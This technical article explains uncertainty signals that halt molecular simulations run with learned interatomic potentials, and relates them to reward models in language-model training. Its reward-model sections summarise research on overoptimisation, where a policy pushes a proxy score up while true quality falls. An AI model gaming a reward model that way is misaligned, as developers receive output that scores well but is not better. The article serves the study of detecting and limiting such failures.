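# Uncertainty-triggered halting in molecular simulation and its use for reward models

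## What learned potentials and reward models predict, and how they fail

Uncertainty-triggered halting is a safeguard in computer simulations of atoms. A fast learned model predicts the forces on the atoms, a second calculation estimates how reliable each prediction is, and the program stops when the estimated reliability falls below a limit. The user can then run a slow quantum-mechanical calculation on that arrangement of atoms and retrain the model on the result. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, trace an early version of this loop to work on neural networks in 2012.

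Developers of language models have a related problem. They train a language model to score well with a reward model, which is a learned approximation of human judgement. Long training tends to produce answers unlike any that people rated, and the reward model's scores for those answers can be badly wrong. How much the simulation methods could help depends first on what learned potentials and reward models predict and how each fails.

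### Simulating atoms step by step

Molecular dynamics computes how a collection of atoms moves. The program starts with a position and velocity for every atom. It computes the force on each atom, divides by the atom's mass to get an acceleration, and uses the acceleration to update the atom's velocity and position over a very short interval. It then repeats the cycle from the new positions and velocities. The resulting sequence of configurations is called the trajectory.

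The interval must be short because atoms vibrate fast, and a long step makes the arithmetic unstable. *Toward Generalizable Surrogate Models for Molecular Dynamics via Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual range as 1 to 5 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating the slower processes that experimenters care about takes billions of steps, and the forces must be recalculated at each one.

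The accurate way to calculate the energy and forces is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that derives them by working out how the electrons spread around the atomic nuclei. DFT makes approximations of its own, but it is the standard that the learned models imitate. It is slow because its computing time typically grows with the cube of the system's size, according to *General-Purpose Machine-Learned Potential for CrCoNi Alloys Enabling Large-Scale Atomistic Simulations* (2026), so twice as many atoms take eight times as long. A learned potential's computing time grows only in proportion to the system's size.

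Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals*, timed DFT and five learned potentials on a cluster of 149 cadmium, selenium and chlorine atoms. One DFT step took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, while the learned potentials took between 6 and 66 milliseconds per step on one such processor. Simulating a nanosecond at 1 femtosecond per step requires a million steps, which would take about 231 days with DFT and five hours with NequIP, a learned potential that took 18 milliseconds per step.

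A learned potential takes the same input as the DFT calculation, namely a configuration (the positions and chemical elements of the atoms), and returns an energy and the forces. Many designs give each atom its own energy contribution V, which depends on the neighbours within a cut-off distance, and add the contributions up:

E = V(neighbours of atom 1) + V(neighbours of atom 2) + …

The force on an atom is minus the slope of E as that atom moves. Training adjusts the parameters inside V until the energies and forces agree with DFT on a set of training configurations. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potentials for a single material, which can be trained on a few thousand such configurations, from general-purpose ones meant to cover much of the periodic table. For both kinds, the fit measures agreement on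 configurations collected beforehand, but a simulation keeps generating new ones.

### Outside the training domain

Tests on lithium show how large the errors from this mismatch can be. Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, simulated 128 lithium atoms at three temperatures and fitted a separate potential to configurations from each. The potential fitted at 300 K, where lithium is a crystal, had a typical force error of 0.016 eV/Å (electronvolts per ångström) at that temperature. Its error was 0.022 eV/Å on the crystal at 450 K and 12.1 eV/Å on the liquid at 900 K, about 750 times the error at 300 K. Judging by the percentage errors in the same tests, the true forces in the liquid are about 0.9 eV/Å, so the predictions there were useless.

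A potential whose training set included liquid lithium had an error of 0.062 eV/Å on the liquid, so the mathematical form could represent it well enough. The 300 K potential failed because its training set contained no liquid. Its output gave no sign of the failure, because the formula returns an energy and forces for all arrangements of atoms, including unphysical ones. Chepkasov and colleagues warn that even a network with millions of parameters can extrapolate without any such sign.

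Errors also compound during a simulation, because the predicted forces determine where the atoms move next. One bad force can carry the system further from the training data, where the next prediction is less accurate. Podryabinkin and Shapeev measured how long a potential with a fixed training set could simulate lithium at its melting temperature before failing. They ended a run when two atoms came closer than 1.5 Å, which practically never happens in real lithium. Half the runs had ended after about 15 picoseconds. They estimated that the corresponding time with true DFT forces would be around 10¹⁰ seconds, or three centuries.

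Their toy example with a single coordinate x shows that a simulation can fail even when the fitted energy has a small average error. The true energy is x² + x³e^(−x²/2), a well that keeps the system near x = 0. A two-term least-squares fit, weighted by how often the system visits each x, gives 0.93x² + 0.21x³, and its average error is small. But near x = −3 the fitted energy reaches a local peak of about 2.7 times the thermal energy, while the true energy is about 8.4 times the thermal energy and still rising. As x decreases further, the fitted energy falls without limit. The system seldom visits this region, so the error there barely affects the fit, but a long enough simulation will cross the false barrier and never return.

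Larger training sets have not removed the problem. *Melt-Quench Failures and Practical Solutions for Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that eight leading general-purpose potentials all failed in simulations that melt a material and cool it quickly into a glass. They produced structures with densities far below the DFT result. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports poor extrapolation. Its method for simulating liquids accurately is to fine-tune the potential repeatedly on configurations from the potential's own runs.

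Low error on held-out data does not show which models are safe either. In the comparison by Usman and colleagues, the Allegro potential had the smallest force error, 12 meV/Å against 28 for NequIP at the same network size. NequIP completed a full nanosecond of simulation, but Allegro's simulation was unstable and remained so after 95 extra DFT calculations. One likely reason is that the training and test configurations all came from the same 7.5 picoseconds of DFT dynamics, while the simulation ran more than a hundred times longer. The comparison covers one cluster at one temperature, so its ranking applies only to that case. However, Behler and colleagues describe the gap between test error and behaviour in simulation as a general problem in the field.

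### Reward models

A reward model starts from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and picks the better one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, fit it with an output that produces a single number, and train that number r(x, y) to account for the choices. The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

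P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives the training loss as the average of −log P over the annotators' choices. If the model gives a response 88%, the loss is 0.13 when the annotator picks it and 2.1 when the annotator picks the other one. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score does not change the probabilities or the loss.

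The reward model then replaces the annotators. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a charge for moving away from the starting model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write the quantity that the algorithm maximises as

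r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y, π₀ is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the charge. A response that the policy has made ten times as likely costs 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the whole term is the KL penalty.

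The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)e^(r(x, y)/β), the same exponential form as the distribution of atomic configurations at a fixed temperature. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards for robots, uses this formula to predict before training which behaviours will become more common. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from π₀, but it does not distinguish wrong scores from correct ones. With β = 0.1, if a response's score is too high by 0.5, its probability relative to an equally good, correctly scored response rises by a factor of e⁵, or nearly 150.

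### Overoptimisation

At first, training against a reward model raises both the score and the true quality of the responses. Later, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as the measure of true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

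They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that two short formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the result at n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller b and overoptimised less. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy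 at a smaller d but did not raise the gold score at any given d, though the team cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

If the reward model's score were the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for high scores would partly select for noise, but true quality would still rise. With equal variances, half of every gain in score would be real. Gao and colleagues therefore expect that most of the fall in gold score comes from responses outside the reward model's training distribution, though they did not isolate the cause by experiment. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, notes more generally that accuracy on the rated responses does not guarantee accuracy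 on the responses an optimised policy produces. The same problem arises when a potential trained on a crystal is used to simulate the liquid.

Coste and colleagues later saw the same rise and fall when they used openly available models and deliberately flipped 25% of the labels. With a single reward model, preventing the fall took a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced final quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports overoptimisation across training methods and model sizes. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, though each round helps less than the last.

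Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K passes about log M, the comparisons contain no more information for further optimisation to use. More data also helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range of the experiments, raises √log M by only 40%. The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and their results fit the law closely. For the smallest reward model, however, plain log M fits about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. The experiments covered best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, but not human labels or actual policy training.

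Besides rising and then falling, true quality can improve steadily, decline from the outset, or decline and later recover, depending on conditions, according to 2025 work cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). A reward model's errors do harm when they favour the responses optimisation is already selecting. Scoring every response too high by the same amount is harmless, because the ranking stays correct. Damage may also not show up in a single quality curve. *CriticHack* describes robot training in which task success rises while one kind of failure becomes more common.

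### Missing data, noisy labels and calibration

An alarm for such failures has to distinguish epistemic uncertainty from label noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data or knowledge, and more labels can reduce it. It was high for the 300 K lithium potential in the liquid, and training on liquid configurations removed nearly all the error. Label noise is disagreement or randomness in the answers themselves. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer one response and 30 the other, asking a thousand more will give a more precise estimate of the split, but the next annotator will still disagree with the majority about 30% of the time. Label noise is large in practice. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%, and when Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. A halting rule needs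 a measure of epistemic uncertainty, such as the disagreement among several models trained on the same task, because a new label helps little where the labels are close to random.

Calibration is how well a model's stated uncertainty matches its actual error. For a potential, Chepkasov and colleagues give the example of 90% prediction intervals, which should contain the DFT value about 90% of the time. A reward model that gives one response an 80% chance of winning in each of 1,000 comparisons is calibrated on those cases if annotators choose that response about 800 times. If they choose it 650 times, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. *RewardUQ* averages such gaps over groups of predictions to get the expected calibration error.

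The parts of the two systems correspond as follows. The last pair is the weakest match, because atoms only move according to the predicted forces, while training pushes the policy towards high scores, including mistaken ones.

| Role | Molecular simulation | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Configuration of atoms | Response to a prompt |
| Learned stand-in | Potential (energy and forces) | Reward model (score) |
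| Reference | DFT calculation | Human judgement |
| Process that uses the predictions | Trajectory | Training run |

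## Signals that a simulation has left the training data

Checking every step of a simulation with DFT would take more computation than running the whole simulation with DFT, so the program needs a warning signal that it can compute without DFT. Researchers compare the predictions of several potentials, compute a Bayesian variance, test whether a configuration lies outside the volume spanned by selected training points, or measure how far an atom lies from the training atoms in a network's internal representation. Each method returns a number for an atom or a configuration, and the user sets a threshold for it. The methods differ in how much computation they need and in which failures they miss.

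### Disagreement within a committee

A committee is a set of potentials trained for the same task. Its members usually share an architecture and a training set, and differ only in their random initial parameters. Training can end at many different parameter settings that fit the data about equally well. *Active Learning of Uniformly Accurate Inter-atomic Potentials for Materials Simulation* (2018) describes how the resulting networks predict nearly the same forces close to the training data and widely different forces far from it, which makes a large spread evidence of missing data.

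Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DP-GEN*, a program that automates the training of potentials, take the standard deviation of the predicted force on each atom and keep the largest value in the configuration:

ε = max over atoms i of √⟨|F_i − ⟨F_i⟩|²⟩

Here F_i is the force that one member predicts on atom i, and the angle brackets denote averages over the members. If four potentials predict forces of 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.05 eV/Å on an atom, all in the same direction, the standard deviation is 0.035 eV/Å. If they predict 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.6 eV/Å instead, it is 0.42 eV/Å. For copper, Zhang and colleagues accepted predictions with ε below 0.05 eV/Å and treated those at 0.20 eV/Å or above as highly unreliable.

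Energy disagreement is a weaker signal, because the energy is one number for the whole configuration and can mask a failure around one atom. If the energy contributions of 1,000 atoms each vary independently by 1 meV across the committee, the total energy varies by √1000 meV, or about 32 meV. If the variation at one atom then rises thirtyfold, to 30 meV, the variation in the total rises to only about 44 meV, an increase of less than 40%.

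Splitting the energy disagreement by atom does not solve this, because DFT supplies only a total energy. Two potentials can agree on the total and on all the forces but divide the energy differently among the atoms. Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, reject a per-atom energy criterion as physically meaningless for this reason. Forces avoid this problem because DFT gives one for each atom. It makes sense to use the maximum force disagreement over atoms rather than the average, since one bad force can ruin a trajectory.

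A fixed threshold in eV/Å treats a spread of 0.1 the same way whether the force itself is 0.1 or 10. Karimitari, Clary and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Fine-Tuning of MACE Interatomic Potentials for Catalysis*, divide the spread by the size of the force:

f_i = σ_i / (|F̄_i| + 0.2 eV/Å)

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of the force on atom i across three potentials, and F̄_i is the mean force. The added 0.2 eV/Å keeps the ratio finite when the mean force is close to zero. A spread of 0.1 eV/Å gives f = 0.5 on an atom with no net force and 0.05 on an atom with a force of 1.8 eV/Å. The threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a spread of 0.04 eV/Å with no net force and 0.24 eV/Å at a force of 1 eV/Å. As printed, the rule ends the simulation when the largest f_i is *below* 0.2. This would let a simulation continue only while the potentials disagree, so the inequality appears to be reversed.

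Larger committees take more compute, both to train and to run in simulation. Chepkasov and colleagues give three to eight members as typical. In tests on tungsten, Shuang and colleagues needed at least ten before the share of configurations flagged as new stabilized. Committees of that size are hard to train for foundation potentials, which are general-purpose potentials pretrained on very large datasets, because training just one can take thousands of GPU-hours. Developers can reduce the compute by letting the members share most of their network, or by training several output layers on top of one model.

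When ensemble members disagree, at least some of them are wrong, but they can also agree and all be wrong, because members with the same architecture and data can make the same mistake in an unfamiliar environment. For example, if they all ignore atoms beyond the same cut-off distance, they all omit the same long-range forces, and the spread of their predictions does not reflect the omission.

### Variance from a Gaussian process

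A Gaussian process produces an uncertainty from a single model. It predicts the value at a new input from that input's similarity to the training inputs, which a function known as the kernel measures. Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues (2019), in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*, built the program FLARE on this method. Its kernel compares two atomic environments (an atom and its neighbours) through the distances within pairs and triplets of atoms. For each component of the force on each atom, FLARE computes a prediction and a variance:

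σ² = k(ρ, ρ) − **k**ᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹**k**

Here ρ is the new environment, the vector **k** holds its similarities to the training environments, the matrix K holds the similarities among the training environments, I is the identity matrix, and σ_n is a noise level. The first term is the variance before any training, and the second is how much the training data reduce it.

With one training environment, the formula for σ² reduces to s² − c²/(s² + σ_n²), where s² is the starting variance and c is the similarity between the new environment and the training one. If s is 1 eV/Å and σ_n is 0.1 eV/Å, a new environment identical to the training one (c = 1) has an uncertainty σ of about 0.10 eV/Å. The uncertainty rises to 0.44 eV/Å at c = 0.9 and to 1 eV/Å at c = 0. The DFT forces affect σ only through the fitted kernel settings and noise level, so σ mainly measures distance from the training data.

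The noise level σ_n represents the part of the forces that the model cannot capture, such as the influence of atoms beyond the cut-off and interactions among more than three atoms. More data would not remove these errors. Unusually, σ_n does not reflect random variation in the data, because repeated DFT calculations on the same atoms give practically the same forces. FLARE estimates σ_n together with the kernel settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training forces.

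The program then requests a DFT calculation if σ for any force component exceeds σ_n, or 2σ_n in some runs. Below σ_n, the expected error from missing data is smaller than the error the model would make even with plenty of data, so a new calculation would help little.

This threshold adjusts to the material. When Vandermause and colleagues melted a simulated aluminium crystal, σ_n rose sharply because the liquid has more varied environments and larger swings in force. The program therefore allowed more epistemic uncertainty in the liquid than in the crystal. A cruder model also has a larger σ_n, so it triggers less readily. Setting the threshold at a higher multiple of σ_n can also delay DFT calls. In a run on silver iodide with the threshold at 2σ_n, the team raised the temperature at 5 picoseconds, but the next DFT call came only at 6.1 picoseconds, a delay they attribute in part to the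 higher threshold.

The variance cannot exceed k(ρ, ρ), the value it reaches when the second term is zero. Vandermause and colleagues trained a model on an aluminium structure with random displacements of up to 5% of the lattice spacing, which gave a σ_n of 11.5 meV/Å. The average epistemic uncertainty correctly exceeded this value on structures with larger displacements. Beyond 20%, however, it was close to its maximum while the true errors kept growing. At 50%, the average force component was 28.6 eV/Å, compared with 0.50 eV/Å in the training structure, and the model greatly underestimated its error. The uncertainty would still trigger a halt there, because its maximum is well above the threshold, but it would not show how large the error is.

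Computing a prediction and its variance takes longer as the training set grows, because the formula compares each new environment with all the stored ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Molecular Dynamics from Bayesian Active Learning*, Xie, Vandermause and colleagues (2022) avoided this slowdown by choosing a kernel for which the sums over training environments can be computed in advance and stored as a fixed set of coefficients. Computing forces and uncertainties together then took 0.76 milliseconds of processor time per atom per step, regardless of the size of the training set. To save memory, they approximated the variance using a simpler kernel than the one for the energy, and the approximation closely follows the exact variance.

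The variance of a single model can measure the uncertainty in each atom's energy contribution. Per-atom energies are a problem for a committee because its models may divide the same total energy among the atoms differently, but a single model's variance doesn't involve comparing two divisions. In a simulation of silicon carbide under rising pressure, this variance spiked when the crystal changed to a denser structure that was missing from the training set.

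### The extrapolation grade

Podryabinkin and Shapeev designed the extrapolation grade for potentials that are linear in their parameters:

E(x) = θ₁b₁(x) + θ₂b₂(x) + … + θ_m b_m(x)

The basis functions b₁ to b_m are fixed functions of the atomic positions, and training sets the parameters θ₁ to θ_m. Select m training configurations, one for each parameter, and write their basis-function values as the rows of a square matrix A. If E₁ to E_m are the energies that the potential gives these configurations, the parameters satisfy θ = A⁻¹(E₁, …, E_m)ᵀ. For a new configuration x, the potential therefore predicts

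E(x) = b(x)θ = C₁E₁ + C₂E₂ + … + C_mE_m, with C = b(x)A⁻¹

The prediction is a weighted sum of the selected energies, and C contains the weights. The extrapolation grade is the largest weight, ignoring signs:

γ = max |C_k|

When γ is at most 1, which Podryabinkin and Shapeev call interpolation, an error in any one of the selected energies is not amplified in the prediction. When γ is 6, one of those errors is multiplied by six. Calculating γ takes only atomic positions and elements, so it needs no DFT result for the new configuration.

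Geometrically, the absolute value of A's determinant is the volume that its rows span, and replacing row k with b(x) multiplies this volume by |C_k|. A configuration whose grade γ is above 1 therefore lies outside the selected set in the sense that swapping it in would enlarge the volume. The MaxVol algorithm selects the set by making such replacements until none would increase the volume by more than a chosen factor. Maximizing the volume is a criterion from statistics called D-optimality. If the training energies contained random noise, the rows with the largest determinant would pass the least noise on to the parameters.

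The toy system from the previous section, with true energy x² + x³e^(−x²/2), makes the calculation concrete. Its potential has two basis functions, x² and x³, so the set needs two training points. Between −4 and 4, the points that span the largest volume are the two ends. The rows of A are (16, −64) and (16, 64), its determinant is 2,048, and the weights are

C₁ = x²(4 − x)/128 and C₂ = x²(4 + x)/128

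At x = 3 the coefficients are 9 × 1/128 = 0.07 and 9 × 7/128 = 0.49, so γ is 0.49. At x = 5 they are −0.20 and 1.76, so γ is 1.76. Replacing the row for x = 4 with (25, 125) raises the determinant from 2,048 to 3,600, a factor of 1.76, which confirms the value of γ at x = 5. The energies in the table are in units of the thermal energy.

| x | C₁ | C₂ | γ | Fitted energy | True energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
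| 2 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 4.00 | 5.08 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 9.01 | 9.30 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 25.04 | 25.00 |
| 8 | −2.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 64.17 | 64.00 |

The fit through these two points is x² + 0.0003x³, and it keeps the system in the well. The ordinary least-squares fit from the previous section approximates the term x³e^(−x²/2) with 0.21x³. The true term shrinks towards zero far from the centre, but 0.21x³ keeps growing in magnitude and, on the negative side, eventually outweighs the quadratic term, which creates the false barrier near x = −3. The fit through −4 and 4 has such a barrier only at about x = −2,000. Its typical error on the configurations that the system visits is larger, 0.46 compared with 0.25, so in this example Podryabinkin and Shapeev gave up some accuracy for reliability.

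The grade's main limitation is that it cannot detect when the basis functions are too simple for the true energy. It measures only how the basis functions at a new point relate to those at the selected points. In the table, the largest error, 1.08, is at x = 2, where γ is only 0.19. At x = 5 and x = 8, the potential extrapolates and is nearly right.

Computing the grade takes little computation. Once the program has stored A⁻¹, it needs about m² multiplications for m basis functions, or 10,000 for the 100 used in the lithium tests. The energy calculation already provides the basis functions.

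A grade for the whole configuration can miss a single odd atom, because each b_j is a sum over atoms. Podryabinkin and Shapeev therefore also defined a version that tests each atom's neighbourhood. *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (2022) applies this version to the atomic cluster expansion, a type of potential with a long, extendable list of basis functions, and uses a separate matrix for each chemical element. Multiplying a basis function by a constant changes b and A in the same way, so the choice of units does not affect γ. The same approach works approximately for nonlinear potentials, with the slopes ∂E/∂θ_j replacing the basis functions, because the energy changes almost linearly with each parameter near the fitted values.

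The per-atom grade depends strongly on how detailed the basis is. Shuang and colleagues tested potentials with 15 to 945 basis functions on tungsten structures with unfamiliar defects. The share of atoms with γ above 1 rose from about 5% for the least accurate potential to about 70% for the most accurate. With few basis functions, very different neighbourhoods can have similar values, and the grade then barely distinguishes them.

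### Why mixed training sets weaken the grade

In the toy example, the training points are at −4 and 4, and γ is below 1 everywhere between them. At x = 0 it is zero, although the nearest training point is four units away. Every point inside the spanned volume counts as covered under this grade, whether or not there is data nearby. This does little harm when the training configurations form one compact group, but a set that mixes several kinds of structure can have large empty regions between groups that also count as covered.

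Shuang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three separate groups of points in a plane. Two points are enough to span a plane, so MaxVol reduces the pooled data to two extreme points from different groups. A new point in the gap had γ = 0.76 against the pooled set, which would count as interpolation, but 6.36, 2.41 and 2.34 against the three groups separately. Pooling can also overestimate γ. A point inside one of the groups scored 1.17 against the pooled set and 0.88 against its own group. When the team scanned the whole region, underestimates were much more common than overestimates.

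Shuang and colleagues then trained potentials on 30 slightly deformed tungsten crystals and 30 small tungsten spheres in vacuum, and tested them on structures that resembled neither. An ideal signal would have flagged every test structure. The grade flagged 75% of the configurations but only 10% of the individual atoms. A committee flagged only 0.08% of the configurations and 0.27% of the atoms. Much of the committee's failure was due to its threshold, which they derived from the errors on the training set. The spheres are much harder to predict than the crystals, and they raised the threshold so high that almost nothing exceeded it.

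Active learning can create this mixture by itself. To label a doubtful atom in a large simulation, some programs cut out a small cluster around it and surround the cluster with vacuum. The atoms on the cut surface then also enter the training set. Their environments are more extreme than any inside a solid, so they enlarge the spanned volume and lower the grades of new environments in later simulations of the solid. Shuang and colleagues suggest selecting only from the atoms at the centres of the clusters.

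Their more general remedy is to divide the training set into groups of similar structures, compute each atom's grade against each group, and keep the smallest. An atom then counts as familiar only if at least one group covers it. In a simulation of fractured tungsten, the ordinary grade flagged a few atoms on the fracture surface, while the grouped version flagged many more, and the additional atoms had larger force errors.

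### Distances in a network's internal representation

Foundation potentials make the problem of mixed data unavoidable, since their training sets cover much of the periodic table. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, adapted the extrapolation grade to this setting. Their version, CALM, starts from numbers that the network has already computed to describe an atom's environment. Together these numbers form a vector **z**, a point in what researchers call the network's latent space. For each chemical element, the team sorts the training atoms' vectors into clusters. The program assigns a new atom to the nearest cluster and computes its Mahalanobis distance from the cluster's centre **μ**:

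d = √[(**z** − **μ**)ᵀΣ⁻¹(**z** − **μ**)]

The matrix Σ describes the cluster's spread in each direction, so d measures distance in units of that spread. If the spread is 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, with no correlation between them, a shift of 0.5 gives d = 0.5 along the first axis and d = 5 along the second.

The grade is γ = d/θ, where θ is a threshold for the cluster. Lysogorskiy and colleagues set θ to the median distance of the cluster's training atoms plus 4.45 times the median absolute deviation. For normally distributed distances, this is the median plus three standard deviations. With a median of 11 and a median absolute deviation of 1, θ is 15.45, and an atom at a distance of 20 has a grade of 1.3. Between 2% and 5% of the training atoms have a grade above 1. CALM is short for "calibrated Mahalanobis", but the calibration only sets this threshold. Unlike the calibration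 defined in the previous section, it does not relate γ to the size of the error.

The new γ has the same name and threshold of 1 as the original, but it is the distance from a cluster's centre rather than the largest weight in a sum. Clustering reduces the gaps within the region that counts as familiar but does not remove them, because each cluster is still a smooth ellipsoid that can include environments absent from the training set.

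The choice of **z** mattered more than the choice of distance. The last hidden layer is a common choice for **z**, but in these networks it is determined by only 17 numbers. An environment with seven neighbours already has 18 independent ways to change shape, so different environments can produce the same vector, and a new one can be mistaken for one in the training data. Lysogorskiy and colleagues therefore used all 7,194 of the network's basis functions and compressed them to 128 numbers with a fixed random projection, which roughly preserves distances.

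This projection failed in another way when used directly. When the researchers stretched a crystal until the neighbours left the cut-off distance, all the basis functions shrank towards zero. Zero was inside the broad cloud of training vectors, so atoms that had lost their neighbours appeared similar to the training data. This happened for all six elements tested. The final version rescales the list of basis functions to unit length before the projection and stores its original length separately, on a logarithmic scale. It detected both stretching and compression, but ranked the force errors slightly less well than the version that had missed the stretching, so a signal that does well on average can still fail on a whole class of configurations.

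Two controlled tests show what CALM responds to. In the first, a potential trained on aluminium in one crystal structure gave grades above 1 for a different structure at every spacing. When an atom was missing from the training structure, the grade was highest next to the gap and returned to normal within a few atomic layers. The second test used alloys of molybdenum and tungsten, which have nearly the same atomic spacing, so composition was almost the only thing that changed. The training alloys contained at most 25% tungsten. The average grade of the tungsten atoms passed 1 when 37.5% of their nearest neighbours were tungsten. This threshold is higher than 25% because a random alloy with 25% tungsten overall already includes some neighbourhoods with more.

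The boundary between interpolation and extrapolation depends on the training data for foundation potentials too. Lysogorskiy and colleagues applied two potentials with the same architecture to the SMAX dataset. The potential trained without SMAX assigned an extrapolation grade above 1 to 28.9% of the dataset's atoms, compared with 3.0% for the one trained with it. Computing the grade added between less than 1% and about 6% to a simulation's computing time. A committee of three potentials tracked the force errors more closely in their comparison, but it needs three evaluations at every step.

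A related method describes a structure by how the network's output would change if its parameters changed slightly. Varga-Umbrich, Weller-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Neural Tangent Kernels for Scalable and Robust Active Learning of MLIPs*, take the slopes of the predicted energy with respect to a subset of the parameters as a feature vector φ. These are the same kind of slopes that extend the extrapolation grade to non-linear potentials. With the training structures' vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ, the uncertainty score is

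s = φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The score is proportional to the variance of a Gaussian process whose kernel is the product of two feature vectors. It is also closely related to the extrapolation grade. For a linear potential φ is simply b(x), and if Φ contains only the rows of A and λ is zero, s equals C₁² + … + C_m². In the toy example this gives 0.25 at x = 3, 3.1 at x = 5 and 40 at x = 8. The grade takes the largest weight, and the variance adds up the squares of all the weights. The score therefore inherits the weakness with mixed data, since it too is zero in the middle of the gap between −4 and 4.

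Slopes of the energy can miss structures that would mainly improve the model's force predictions, so Varga-Umbrich and colleagues also computed slopes of the predicted forces. They combined these across atoms using the root mean square, because the forces in a structure add up to zero and a plain average of their slopes would cancel. The combination of energy and force slopes selected the best training data from a pool of 200,000 catalyst structures, judged by the errors of the retrained potential. On three sets of molecular reactions, energy slopes alone still worked best. The method needs one pretrained network, whereas their committee of three required training four models in total. Scoring about 200,000 structures took hours, so the method is better suited to choosing from a stored collection than to checking every step of a running simulation.

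## Halting, relabelling and resuming a simulation

A warning signal protects a simulation only if the program acts on it. The program can stop to run DFT and retrain the potential, save the doubtful configuration for later, or carry on with a cruder potential. The choice affects how many DFT calculations the user needs and which events the simulation can show.

### The on-the-fly loop

Podryabinkin and Shapeev combine simulation and training in a loop that runs at every time step:

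1. Predict the energy and forces for the current configuration.
2. Compute the uncertainty score.
3. If the score is no higher than the threshold, go to step 7.
4. Pause the simulation and run DFT on the configuration.
5. Add the DFT energy and forces to the training set.
6. Refit the potential and predict the forces again.
7. Move the atoms by one time step and return to step 1.

Because of the new prediction in step 6, the atoms never move on the forces that triggered the alarm.

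FLARE, the Gaussian-process program, follows the same loop but adds only the most uncertain atoms from each DFT calculation to its training set. Vandermause and colleagues added 1 to 30 atoms each time. With 30 atoms per calculation, a model of aluminium oxide needed only 16 calculations. *Low-index mesoscopic surface reconstructions of Au surfaces using Bayesian force fields* started the loop with an empty training set, so every atom counted as uncertain and the program called DFT immediately.

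Halts are frequent at the start and then become rare. In Podryabinkin and Shapeev's lithium runs, most came in the first 1 to 5 picoseconds. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a simulation of melting aluminium that needed 500 DFT calculations in the first 25 picoseconds and 69 in the next 225. Even when DFT calculations are rare, they can take the largest share of the computing time. Xie and colleagues found this in a run of 100,000 steps on 72 atoms of silicon carbide, which collected only 14 configurations, after they had sped up the calculation of forces and uncertainties.

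### Labelling in batches

A program can also let the simulation continue, collect doubtful configurations and label them together. It can then compare the candidates before running DFT, to avoid labelling near-duplicates.

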